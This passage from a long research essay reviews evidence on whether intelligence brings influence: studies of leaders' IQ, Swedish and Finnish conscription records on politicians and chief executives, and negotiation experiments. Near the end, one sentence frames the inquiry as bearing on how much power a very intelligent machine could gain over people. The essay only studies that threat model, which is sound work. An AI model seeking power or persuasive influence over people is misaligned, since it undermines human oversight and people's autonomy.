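The study measured what colleagues thought of the managers, not objective results. Antonakis and his coauthors stress this limit and expect intelligence to matter more for objective results and at the top of organizations. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* also notes earlier research in which groups with smarter leaders did better by objective measures.

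American presidents may show the same split. Estimates of their intelligence correlate .55 with historians' ratings of their performance, according to Antonakis and colleagues, yet the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". But only about 40 people have been president, none took an IQ test, and historians may credit successful presidents with more intelligence than they had.

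A bright leader who gets good results but poor ratings still has a problem if promotion depends on the ratings. HEC Lausanne, the business school where Antonakis works, raises the possibility that people who would do well in a task-focused top job will not get the chance because their subordinates and peers did not rate them highly earlier in their careers.

### Tests in much larger samples

Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) popularized a broader claim, that IQ points above about 120 bring no measurable real-world advantage. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested this by comparing ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life in four representative US and British cohorts totaling 48,558 people. Higher ability was associated with better outcomes in most cases. Allowing for a curved relationship explained on average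 only another 0.1% of the variance, and the larger curves mostly did not replicate in other cohorts or survey waves. The researchers found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping, and no support for the idea that they did harm.

A sample of this size should include more than 4,000 people with IQs above 120 and about 1,100 above 130, so it is far better suited to finding a decline than the study of managers. It could still miss a small one. If the top 2% did a fifth of an SD worse than a straight line predicts, the difference would account for only about 0.1% of the variance because the group is so small. More importantly, the outcomes did not include colleagues' ratings of a leader. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether followers understand a very intelligent boss, though it is strong evidence against a general penalty for high intelligence.

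Research on job performance gives similar results. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* cites a meta-analysis in which only 5–6% of studies found a curved relation between cognitive ability and job performance, about as many as tests at the usual 5% level would produce by chance. Antonakis and colleagues object that many earlier studies were too small to detect a curve and did not correct for measurement error. The objection about size is fair, but it does not apply to the four cohorts.

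Swedish data seem to support a plateau. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used the test scores of 59,000 men who had gone through military conscription. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Job prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges, members of parliament and similar professions were unrelated to cognitive ability.

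Very intelligent men may still gain from their extra ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how intelligent high earners are, which doesn't show how much highly intelligent men earn. For example, if 1% of 10,000 men with an IQ of 115 and 10% of 100 men with an IQ of 145 reach the best-paid jobs, those jobs go to 100 men from the first group and 10 from the second. The average IQ in those jobs is only about 118, even though the men with an IQ of 145 were ten times as likely to get one.

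Luck can produce the slight dip at the top in a similar way. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next more likely. Moderately able people are common, so a few of them will have a long run of luck and reach the very top, where they outnumber the rare people of exceptional ability. The most successful people are then less able on average than those slightly below them, even though greater ability never lowers anyone's chance of success in the model.

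The plateau may also be peculiar to the Swedish data. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary draft, repeated the analysis on Finnish conscripts, in samples of at least 336,000 men. Average ability kept rising with earnings, and rose faster near the top. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average score at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. In a more direct test, average earnings rose with ability across the whole range. The Finnish data record the highest wages less precisely, which should have made a plateau more likely to appear. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differ.

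### Decline, plateau or distance from the group

The cohort and Finnish data make it hard to believe that intelligence generally becomes a handicap, or stops helping, above an IQ of 120. The narrower claim, that colleagues rate very bright managers lower, rests on a small number of managers and on a type of fitted curve that must turn down at some point. A plateau in the ratings fits the same data about as well.

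A gap in intelligence between the leader and the group is a more plausible explanation for such a plateau or decline than high IQ itself. But the study of managers did not test this directly, because it did not measure their subordinates' intelligence. Instead, the researchers took an average of about 106 from the test publisher's figures for clerks and office workers, added 18 points, and predicted a peak at 124. The observed peak of 120 was within the margin of error.

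That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theory could also have fit other results. The 18-point figure is based on the assumption that IQs vary as much within the managers' teams as in the whole population. If the SD within teams was 12 points, Simonton's formula puts the peak at exactly 120. If the managers' job was only to look after relationships, the predicted peak is about 115. A proper test would compare teams with different average IQs and check whether the peak moves with the average. Antonakis and colleagues describe their study as the first direct test of the theory and call for larger and more varied samples.

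If the penalty depends on the gap in intelligence between leaders and the people around them, it should be smallest where leaders have the most power, because senior executives and politicians mostly deal with colleagues who are well above average themselves. Hollingworth noticed something similar among gifted children, who became less isolated as they grew up and could seek out people like themselves. Antonakis and colleagues expect the peak to come at a much higher IQ for chief executives, or not at all. In the Swedish records covered in the next section, the relation between chief executives' intelligence and their pay is nearly linear.

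## Chief executives and politicians in Nordic conscription records

Most of the research covered so far is about ordinary managers and leaders of small groups, who have limited power. Records from Sweden and Finland include people with more power. For decades both countries tested most young men for military service, and researchers have since matched the scores with registers of who became a chief executive, a mayor or a member of parliament. As in the British cohorts, the men were tested long before any of them held power, in this case at about 18, and the records include men who never led anybody.

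### The Swedish test

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses the test scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980, about 90% of whom went through enlistment. The written test covers problem solving, induction, and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension. The men had good reason to try hard because better results led to more rewarding military placements, and they took the test before any university education could affect their scores.

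The army converts the results to a nine-point stanine ("standard nine") scale. Each score from 2 to 8 covers half a standard deviation, and scores of 1 and 9 cover everyone below and above that range.

| Score | Share of men | Approximate IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 96 to 104 |
| 6 | 17% | 104 to 111 |
| 7 | 12% | 111 to 119 |
| 8 | 7% | 119 to 126 |
| 9 | 4% | above 126 |

Scores below 5 mirror those above it. The scale's main weakness is its ceiling, because everyone more than about 1.75 SDs above the average gets a 9, whether his IQ is 127 or 160. We can therefore learn a lot from these records about how bright men differ from average ones, but very little about differences between bright and exceptional men.

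Men who scored at least 5 also had an interview with a psychologist, who rated their potential as military leaders on the same scale. This leadership score combines social maturity, psychological energy (such as perseverance), intensity (such as taking the initiative) and emotional stability. It correlates at .34 with the cognitive score, but the psychologists saw the cognitive result before the interview, and some may have been more impressed by men they knew to be clever.

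About 40% of men have no leadership score because they scored below 5 on the cognitive test. They would probably have received lower leadership scores too, and fewer of them became politicians, so including them would probably widen the gap in leadership scores between politicians and other men.

### Swedish politicians

Average scores rise with each step up in Swedish politics. The table pools the elections from 1991 to 2010.

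| Group | Cognitive score | SDs above all men | Equivalent IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 0 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Nominated for a municipal council but not elected | 5.6 | 0.26 | 104 | 5.6 |
| Elected to a municipal council | 6.0 | 0.47 | 107 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 0.68 | 110 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 0.84 | 113 | 6.8 |

Swedish politicians earned more than average before they took office. Some economic models predict that less able people are more likely to enter politics, because able people can earn more elsewhere and so give up more by entering.

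Swedes vote mainly for a party, and the party ranks its candidates on a list that largely determines who gets its seats. Dal Bó and colleagues found that candidates at the top of the list have a higher average cognitive score than those in each of the next seven places. They suggest that party members compete by offering good arguments and policy proposals. If so, intelligence helps people rise partly by helping them persuade their colleagues. But the data do not show how parties rank candidates, and a party may instead promote members who prepare well for meetings.

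Family background explains little of the pattern for local councillors. Their cognitive scores are about a third of an SD higher than their own brothers' scores, a gap 70% as large as the one between councillors and all men. If rich or well-connected families simply placed their sons in politics, councillors would score no higher than their brothers. Brothers' intelligence scores typically correlate at about .5, so even if parties chose people purely for their own intelligence, the gap between councillors and their brothers would be only about half the gap between councillors and all men. The councillors' fathers also had average incomes. Background matters more in parliament, where 24% of members' fathers had worked in higher white-collar jobs, compared with 10% of fathers in the population.

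The army tested only men, although women make up 42% of Swedish members of parliament and 25% of mayors. For women, researchers have to rely on an indirect measure, earnings relative to others of the same sex and similar age, education and line of work. By this measure, female politicians stand out from other women at least as much as male politicians do from other men. However, among men the measure correlates only .17 with the cognitive score, so it is weak evidence about the intelligence of female politicians.

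### Parties and voters in Finland

Finnish voters have more say over who gets elected. Each voter writes down one candidate's number. A party wins seats in proportion to its candidates' combined votes, and its seats go to the candidates with the most personal votes. Parties almost always list their candidates alphabetically, so voters can't tell from the order whom the party prefers.

In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues matched military test scores with results from six rounds of municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. Comparing losing candidates with the population shows how candidates differ before the vote, and comparing winners with losers shows whom voters prefer. The differences below are in standard deviations.

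| Test | Losing candidates compared with all men | Winners compared with losers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Visuospatial reasoning | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Leadership motivation | +0.34 | +0.10 |
| Energy | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Dutifulness | +0.25 | +0.16 |

The voters' choice adds as much to the politicians' advantage in arithmetic as everything that happens before the vote, though it adds somewhat less in verbal reasoning. Voters therefore favour more intelligent candidates, but a difference of 0.17 SDs is only 2 or 3 IQ points.

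This is not necessarily because clever candidates campaign more persuasively. In a survey after the 2017 election, about half of voters said they knew their candidate personally, and fewer than 10% had learned about the candidate through the campaign. The median candidate spent less than €200.

Voters may instead judge candidates by their careers. About a quarter of candidates win a seat. With other test scores held equal, each additional standard deviation of arithmetic ability goes with a 4.4 percentage point higher chance of winning. Among candidates with similar education, occupation and income, this falls to 2.5 points, so much of the advantage may come from having a good job or a degree.

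Selection before the vote is harder to explain, because people decide whether to stand and parties decide whether to accept them. Local party activists told the researchers that in small municipalities the parties accept most reasonable people who ask. Parties probably choose more carefully when they have enough candidates to fill the list to its legal limit, and losing candidates on full lists did score slightly higher than those on lists that weren't full. Jokela and colleagues conclude that self-selection, parties and voters probably all play a part, but cannot measure how much each contributes.

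Wanting to lead predicts standing for election much better than intelligence does. The test of leadership motivation measures how much a person likes to take charge in groups and influence other people. With other traits held equal, people with one SD more of this motivation are 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points more likely to stand, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 points for arithmetic. Only about 1.8% of people stand, so half a point is a large increase.

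Members of the Finnish parliament score about three quarters of an SD above the population in verbal reasoning, two thirds in arithmetic and a quarter in visuospatial reasoning. They differ more in leadership motivation, scoring about 1.1 SDs above the population. Many intelligent people may therefore have little power because they never tried to get any.

### Chief executives

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the Swedish records to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. Besides the cognitive score, they used height and a noncognitive score. The noncognitive score again came from a psychologist's interview about traits such as maturity and emotional stability, but it covers conscripts at all levels of cognitive ability.

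The median chief executive of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 17% of men in cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 8% in noncognitive ability and the top 26% in height. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives were in the top 5% in cognitive ability.

Chief executives stand out more when the three traits are combined. The researchers weighted each trait by how strongly it predicts becoming a chief executive, which gave 58% of the weight to noncognitive ability, 31% to cognitive ability and 12% to height. By this combined measure, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% of men. The weights imply that an extra centimetre of height raises a man's predicted chance of becoming a chief executive about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

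Men who ran larger companies had higher cognitive ability scores. Heads of small companies averaged 0.45 standard deviations above the population, and heads of large ones averaged 1.04. Men who had inherited the leadership of a family firm averaged only 0.30, and founders of family firms averaged 0.32.

Among chief executives, pay rises almost linearly with all three traits, which is relevant to the claim that leaders can be too intelligent. To check whether pay peaks at some cognitive score and then falls, the researchers divided the men with the top score into four groups, each representing about 1% of the population. A straight line still fitted the data well. About 1,900 chief executives had the top score, compared with roughly 10 managers above an IQ of 128 in the study in the previous section. However, a board may pay a chief executive well even if the staff find him hard to follow.

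The relation is close to a straight line, but individual chief executives are widely scattered around it. An extra SD of cognitive ability goes with about 13% higher pay when the other two traits are equal. Together, the three traits account for only about 7% of the variance in chief executives' pay, equivalent to a correlation of about .26. They also explain little of the pay gap between these men and everyone else. Heads of large companies earn about 12 times as much as men outside the top jobs and professions, and still almost 10 times as much after adjustment for the three traits.

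### How much intelligence raises the odds of high office

An average IQ of 113 for members of parliament may not sound impressive, but even a moderate difference in averages can have a large effect on the odds. Suppose that the scores of all men follow a normal curve, and that the scores of members of parliament follow a curve of the same width centred 0.84 SDs higher. The height of a normal curve at a distance *z* from its centre is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2). For men who are *x* SDs above the average, the height of the members' curve divided by the height of the curve for all men is

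exp(−(*x* − 0.84)²/2) / exp(−*x*²/2) = exp(0.84*x* − 0.35).

This ratio is 0.7 for a man of average intelligence and 3.8 for a man with an IQ of 130, 2 SDs above the average, so the second man is about 5.4 times as likely to be a member of parliament. His chance is still small, because only about 200 of Sweden's 3.4 million adult men sit in parliament at any time. It is about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 24,000 for the average man.

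The calculation assumes that the two curves have the same width. Adams and colleagues published the share of chief executives and of all men at each point of the scale, so we can test the method on them. Chief executives' scores vary less than those of all men. If their SD is *s* times that of all men and their average is *d* SDs higher, the odds ratio for a man 2 SDs above the average becomes exp(2 − 2(1 − *d*)/*s*²). The last column of the table compares men who scored 9, who average about 2.1 SDs above the mean, with men who scored 5.

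| Company's assets (Swedish kronor) | *d* | *s* | Odds ratio assuming equal spread | Odds ratio using actual spread | Odds ratio from published shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 million | 0.45 | 0.85 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.75 | 0.77 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 0.88 | 0.73 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Over 10 billion | 1.04 | 0.63 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 12 |

The simple formula gives the right order of magnitude but overestimates the odds in the first three groups. The last row is uncertain because it includes only 148 chief executives, of whom about 25 scored 9 and 11 scored 5. The third group's average score is the closest to that of members of parliament. If members' scores vary as little as that group's, a man with an IQ of 130 is about four times as likely as an average man to reach parliament, rather than five times.

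These odds are consistent with the weak correlations in earlier sections. We can convert them into correlations as we did for the British cohorts. About 1 man in 17,000 is a member of parliament, so members should average 4.1 SDs above the mean in the underlying tendency to become one. They average 0.84 SDs above the mean in cognitive ability, so the implied correlation is 0.84/4.1, or about .20. The same calculation gives about .27 for heads of large companies. Both are close to the meta-analytic estimates of .21 and .27 for leadership.

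### Where the ablest men go

Sweden's most intelligent men mostly do not run the country. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with people in other occupations in 2011. The politicians' averages are slightly lower in this comparison than in the data pooled across elections.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
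| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Doctors score about half an SD (8 IQ points) higher than members of parliament in cognitive ability. The true gap may be larger, because 28% of doctors have the top score and some would have scored higher on a scale with no ceiling. The academics have high cognitive scores but the lowest leadership scores in the table.

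One explanation is that Swedish universities admit students by their school grades, so anyone who wants to become a doctor must first do very well at school, while politics has no such requirement. Figures from Adams and colleagues imply that a man with the top cognitive score is about 23 times as likely to be a doctor as a man with a score of 5, and 10 times as likely to be an engineer, but only about twice as likely to run a company of any size.

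There are also very few powerful jobs. About 53,000 men in these records have the top score. Roughly 7,600 are engineers, 2,600 are doctors and 25 run a large company. Even if every large company and every seat in parliament went to a man with the top score, almost all such men would be doing something else.

Many able men also don't want these jobs. Where mayors earn more relative to local people, the candidates at the top of the party lists have higher cognitive scores, by 0.19 SDs for each SD of the mayor's relative pay. In occupations where pay rises steeply with age, the people who enter politics outscore their colleagues by less, probably because the most able have more to lose by leaving. Money is not the only motive, however, because local councillors are mostly part-time and receive little pay, yet they score well above the local average even in parties that never appoint the mayor.

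Adams and colleagues doubt that preferences can explain who becomes a chief executive. About 18,000 men who had already chosen careers in corporate management had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. That is more than 100 men for every large-company chief executive in the data. If preferences were the main explanation, most of these men would have to dislike the idea of the top job. The researchers suggest that experience, connections and luck, which they did not measure, also matter.

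This is a good argument against explaining everything by career choice, but it doesn't show that the measured traits are unimportant. With only 148 jobs, at least 99% of the 18,000 men would not have got one even if companies had chosen strictly by these traits. A fairer comparison would include only men who had tried to get a top job, but the records do not identify them.

### Office and influence

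High office is also an imperfect measure of influence over other people. Dal Bó and colleagues describe ability as rising steadily with political power, but they also report that Swedes commonly see mayors as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, because municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Mayors have lower average cognitive scores than these members, so if we ranked the two offices by influence instead of by level of government, average scores would rise up to members of parliament and then drop for mayors.

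Holding an office is also weak evidence of how a person got it. A party may promote someone for being persuasive, for being reliable or for knowing the budget, and only persuasiveness involves changing people's minds. An heir may become chief executive of a family firm without having to convince anyone but his parents.

Intelligence also explains little of how chief executives use their power. Adams and colleagues followed about 1,700 chief executives who had moved between companies to see which habits they kept. The more intelligent executives tended to borrow more and make slightly more acquisitions, but the traits studied accounted for no more than about 3% of the differences between executives in any policy.

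In Finland, municipalities whose councillors had higher reasoning scores also had healthier public finances. This could be because prosperous places elect more intelligent councillors, so Jokela and colleagues looked at close races between candidates of the same party, where a few votes decided whether a high scorer or a low scorer won the seat. In these races, the estimated benefits of electing people with better verbal or arithmetic reasoning were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Electing more people with high leadership motivation did seem to improve the finances.

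## Negotiation: dividing a fixed sum and finding joint gains

Negotiation tests influence more directly than holding high office does, because a negotiator always needs the other side to agree. Researchers can also score the result in money or points. In experiments, more intelligent negotiators get barely better deals for themselves than less intelligent ones, which suggests that intelligence doesn't give people much power over each other. They do seem somewhat better at finding deals that suit both sides, but much of the benefit can go to the other side.

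### How researchers score a negotiation

In a typical experiment, two people, often business students, receive private instructions for opposing roles and talk until they reach a deal or give up. The simplest exercises have one issue, such as a price. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. Suppose the seller should take no less than $10 and the buyer should pay no more than $35. At $20 the seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $15. At $30 the seller gains $20 and the buyer gains $5. The two gains add up to $25 at any agreed price, so the bargaining is purely distributive.

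With two issues, the total can change. A job candidate and an employer might negotiate over holiday and the starting date, with these points at stake:

| Term | Candidate's points | Employer's points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days' holiday | 0 | 200 |
| 25 days' holiday | 400 | 100 |
| 30 days' holiday | 800 | 0 |
| Start on 1 September | 200 | 0 |
| Start on 1 August | 100 | 400 |
| Start on 1 July | 0 | 800 |

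If they meet halfway on both issues, at 25 days' holiday and 1 August, each side gets 500 points. If the candidate accepts 1 July in return for 30 days, each side gets 800. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,600 because each side gives way on the issue it cares less about. If both issues had been worth 500 points to both sides, every possible deal would have totaled 1,000, leaving only the split to negotiate.

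Neither side sees the other's points, so people can easily miss such a trade. Many assume that whatever is good for them must be bad for the other side, which psychologists call the fixed-pie bias. Fulmer and Barry argued in *The Smart Negotiator* (2004) that intelligence should help, because intelligent people learn more quickly what the other side wants and are less prone to such biases.

The two sides' interests still conflict after they find the trade. The candidate could hold out for 1 August, gaining another 100 points while the employer loses 400. Researchers therefore score joint gain (the total) separately from individual gain (each side's own points). Many also measure subjective value, which is how people felt about the deal and about each other.

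### Haggling over a price and designing a contract

Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, compared the two kinds of bargaining. The participants were business students with an average age of 26, and a small part of their course grade depended on the result. Barry and Friedman measured intelligence with the GMAT, a business school admission test of verbal and mathematical ability.

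In the first experiment, 184 pairs negotiated the price of an industrial product, with the reservation prices of $10 and $35 used above. GMAT scores correlated .09 with gains among buyers and .02 among sellers, and neither correlation was statistically significant. A buyer who scored one SD above average gained about 50 cents more per unit, and a seller about 11 cents more, compared with a typical gain of $12.50.

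These results do not rule out a small effect. The average of the two correlations is about .06, with a margin of error of about .11. Even at the top of that range, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would have only a 55% chance of bargaining better. The students also varied less in ability than people in general. If the spread of scores in the population were twice that among the students, the usual correction would raise the average correlation to about .11.

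The students' goals mattered much more. The price they had hoped for correlated .57 with gains among buyers and .60 among sellers. Goals had almost no relation to GMAT scores, and sellers with higher scores made less ambitious opening offers. But the students reported their goals after the negotiation, so some may have adjusted their memory to fit the result.

Extraversion was a disadvantage. The average price was $18 when an extraverted seller met an introverted buyer and $23 when the roles were reversed, though only 34 pairs had such a contrast. Extraverts made counteroffers closer to the other side's first offer, perhaps because they paid more attention to the other person than to their own plans.

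In the second, more complicated experiment, 49 pairs of students negotiated, with one student representing the developer of a shopping mall and the other a large store that planned to rent space there. They had to write a contract clause on how freely the store could use or sublet the space, with no list of options to choose from. Two doctoral students then rated the 43 agreements for their value to each side and for how well they served both sides' interests.

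Intelligence did predict the outcome here. The pair's combined GMAT score correlated .40 with the joint value of the deal and .50 with the rating of how well it served both sides. Pairs in which both students scored at or above the median reached a joint value of 8.9, compared with 8.0 for mixed pairs and 7.5 for pairs in which both scored below it. But only 38 of the pairs that agreed had GMAT scores for both members, so the true correlation with joint value could plausibly be from .1 to .6.

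### When the other side gets the benefit

The extra value came from the developer's intelligence, but most of it went to the store. Developers' GMAT scores correlated .50 with the store's result and -.26 with their own, although the second figure could be due to chance. The store representatives' own scores made little difference to either side's result. Barry and Friedman suggest that the more intelligent developers understood what the store needed and could provide it at little loss to themselves, but got nothing extra in return.

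These developers may instead have given more away. The two sides' results correlated -.69 across all the deals, so if intelligence had only made developers more generous, it should have correlated about .50 × -.69 = -.35 with their own results, close to the -.26 observed. But generosity alone would not explain why more intelligent pairs also made deals that served both sides' interests better. The most likely explanation is a mixture of problem solving and concessions.

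In 2008, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues reported a similar result from a later experiment in which business students negotiated with more partners. According to *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, an article from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, highly intelligent students created more value but claimed slightly less of it, so intelligence had no significant effect on their own performance. Creative students also found clever trades but did not score above average overall.

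In *Sense and sensibility*, Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) did not find even the benefit for joint gains. They had 65 pairs, mostly of students in Switzerland, play a recruiter and a job candidate negotiating eight terms, including salary, holiday and moving expenses. On two terms the sides' interests were directly opposed, on two they were identical, and on four the sides could gain by trading. Participants earned up to 32 Swiss francs extra depending on their points, and averaged 19.

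Schlegel and colleagues measured general mental ability with a 20-minute reasoning test. Scores correlated .02 with people's own points and -.01 with the pair's total. The pairs averaged 9,450 of a possible 13,200 points, so intelligent people had plenty of room to find better trades. But with 64 pairs, the study would miss a true correlation of .2 with joint gains about two times in three. Schlegel and colleagues also point out that Barry and Friedman's contract left more room for inventing solutions, and that the GMAT tests more skills than the reasoning test.

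Emotion recognition ability did predict results. Participants watched 83 short videos of actors expressing 14 emotions and tried to name the emotion in each. Recruiters who did better on this test reached deals with higher joint gains, and the candidates they negotiated with earned more points, but the recruiters' own points hardly differed. The people they negotiated with also tended to find them more cooperative and likeable.

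This evidence is only suggestive. Only the recruiters' ability predicted the joint gains. The effect on joint gains was larger among women, but the effect on the candidate's points was, if anything, larger among men, and these two patterns are hard to reconcile. The researchers also estimated many effects at once. In the models for individual results, 6 of the 36 coefficients for the emotion recognition test were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2 expected by chance. None of the 36 coefficients for general mental ability were significant.

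Skill at reading emotions can also benefit the negotiator who has it. In *Reading your Counterpart*, Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues (2007) found that sellers in Singapore who recognized facial expressions better created more value and claimed a larger share of it. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the Singapore and Swiss results differ because the participants had different motives. The participants in Singapore were business students in a management class, who may have cared about their reputation as negotiators, whereas the Swiss participants had heard that the task was important for everyday life. If this explanation is right, the skill can benefit either side, depending on what the person who has it wants.

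A negotiator who makes a deal better for the other side has influenced the outcome, but has not gained power over the other person. In a single negotiation, this skill benefits the negotiator only if it also brings them a larger share, but it can help in later ones. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) ran two rounds of negotiation and found that people who felt better about the first round earned more in the second, both individually and jointly, even after adjusting for first-round earnings. They were also more eager to negotiate with the same person again, while earning more in the first round had no effect on this eagerness.

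Other research also suggests that people value more in a negotiating partner than concessions. In *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* (2026), students rated their partners on qualities such as trustworthiness and listening, and said whether they wanted to work with them again. They preferred women, although women and men reached the same economic results. A negotiator may therefore gain future business without giving up any money. But Schlegel and colleagues found no clear link between negotiators' general mental ability and how cooperative or likeable the other side found them, so it's doubtful that intelligence brings this kind of goodwill.

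### The reversal of a consensus

For decades, most negotiation researchers believed that individual differences hardly matter. An influential 1975 review by Jeffrey Rubin and Bert Brown had found contradictory results. For example, authoritarian people bargained less cooperatively in 9 of 16 experiments, and the other 7 showed no relation.

Such a count can mislead. If a trait truly correlates .2 with bargaining results and each study has 100 participants, about half of the studies will find a statistically significant correlation. A reader who counts the studies will think the evidence is contradictory, although every study measured the same real effect. Pooling the data in a meta-analysis avoids this problem.

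Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) rejected the old consensus in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*. They looked separately at individual gain, joint gain, and how the negotiator and the other side felt. Cognitive ability and emotional intelligence each predicted more than one of these outcomes. Of the five broad personality traits, all except conscientiousness predicted at least one.

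This shows that individual differences have some effect, but not that the effect is large. A later review, Elfenbein's *Individual differences in negotiation* (2021), still described the results as relatively weak. An earlier review with the same main title reports that intelligence and creativity consistently help people reach agreements that benefit both sides, and that positive expectations and comfort with negotiating consistently predict better performance. There is much less evidence that intelligence increases a negotiator's individual gain.

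The exception for conscientiousness may come from the exercises. Conscientious people tend to prepare carefully, but most experiments give them little to prepare. In *From Preparation to Performance*, Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein used a complex simulation that required a lot of planning, and found that conscientious people planned more and claimed more value. Intelligence might also matter more in a harder exercise, as it did when Barry and Friedman's students had to write their own contract.

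### Why some people are reliably better negotiators

Most studies measure a trait and check whether it predicts the result of one negotiation. If no trait does, people may all be equally good at negotiating, or the researchers may have measured the wrong traits. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by having the same people negotiate several times with different partners.

Suppose the average score is 50 points. Ann scores 58, 61, 59 and 62 with four partners, while Ben scores 75, 40, 62 and 23. Ann is reliably better than average, and we know this without measuring her personality or intelligence. Ben averages 50, and his results depend on the partner, the task or luck.

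Elfenbein and colleagues used this design in a 2008 study, described in the Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* They divided nearly 150 business students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group, using a new exercise each time, such as a merger or the purchase of a car. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variance in performance. Part of this may be motivation, since a student who does not take classroom exercises seriously will do badly in all of them.

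Many traits may each contribute a little to performance, which would help explain why people differ so much when intelligence explains so little. A trait that correlates .2 with performance explains 4% of the variance, so it would take 11 or 12 such traits, all uncorrelated, to explain 46%. Intelligence could be one of them and still be nearly useless for predicting who will do well.

The effects of intelligence on a negotiator's own score may also cancel out. Suppose an extra SD of intelligence adds 100 points to the total, of which the negotiator would normally get half, but also leads the negotiator to concede 50 points more. The negotiator's score does not change, and the other side gains 100 points. A researcher who looks only at negotiators' own scores would conclude that intelligence has no effect.

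Attitudes and habits seem to predict success better. In the 2008 study, students did better if they cared more about their own outcome or believed that people can learn to negotiate. *Who Makes An Effective Negotiator?* (2017) describes research on behaviours that stay the same from one negotiation to the next. Those that predicted performance were mostly assertive. The attitudes may partly result from success, because people who usually get good deals have reason to expect them.

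How well someone negotiates also depends partly on the partner. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues studied twins to separate how well people negotiate in general from how well they do with a particular partner. A blunt person might do well against someone who hates conflict and badly against someone equally blunt. An average across partners hides some of this variation.

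### From role-plays to real negotiations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short exercises with little at stake. In *Embracing Complexity*, a review of negotiation research, Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2022) warn that the field relies on simplified simulations among strangers and that its results are surprisingly hard to apply. Tactics that work between two strangers may fail between friends or in a group.

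Even small payments can change the results. Schlegel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which emotional intelligence predicted higher joint gains only when participants' pay depended on their points. Without such pay, some people may care more about getting along than about winning points. We don't know whether higher stakes, as in a negotiation over a house or a merger, would change the results further.

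The exercises probably understate how much intelligence helps a negotiator. The instructions usually tell people what they want, how much each term is worth to them and when to walk away. In a real negotiation, people have to work this out themselves, and someone who misjudges the value of a company can lose more than any bargaining tactic would recover. Sharma and colleagues found stronger effects in field data than in the laboratory, though they reported this for individual differences generally, not just for intelligence. People outside the laboratory aren't randomly assigned to strong and weak positions, so part of those stronger effects may come from the positions they hold. *Predicting Negotiation Performance from Personality Traits* (Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2018) reports that field studies are rare, and its own field study examined personality across several occupations,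 not intelligence.

Experiments also leave out the choice of a partner. Elfenbein notes that people outside the laboratory often choose whom to deal with, and look for someone reliable and easy to work with. A negotiator who gives the other side a good deal may therefore get more offers, an effect that researchers cannot observe in a single session with an assigned stranger.

Perhaps the most important omission from the experiments is alternatives to a deal, because the researchers decide who has a good one. Boothby and colleagues call a good alternative one of the greatest sources of power in a negotiation. Suppose an employer would pay up to $70,000, and two equally skilled negotiators each settle halfway between that figure and the least they would accept. The first has another offer at $60,000 and gets $65,000. The second has no other offer, would accept $50,000, and gets $60,000. If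 intelligence helped the first candidate earn the qualifications that brought the other offer, it raised that candidate's salary by $5,000 without making the candidate more persuasive.

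## Selling, charisma and one-to-one persuasion

Persuasion requires changing what a listener believes or wants, whereas a negotiator can win a better price without changing anyone's opinion. The argument about how much power a very intelligent machine could gain over people depends heavily on whether more intelligent people are more persuasive. Few researchers seem to have tested this directly, and most of the evidence concerns related skills, such as selling, seeming charismatic or lying convincingly.

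### What a direct test would require

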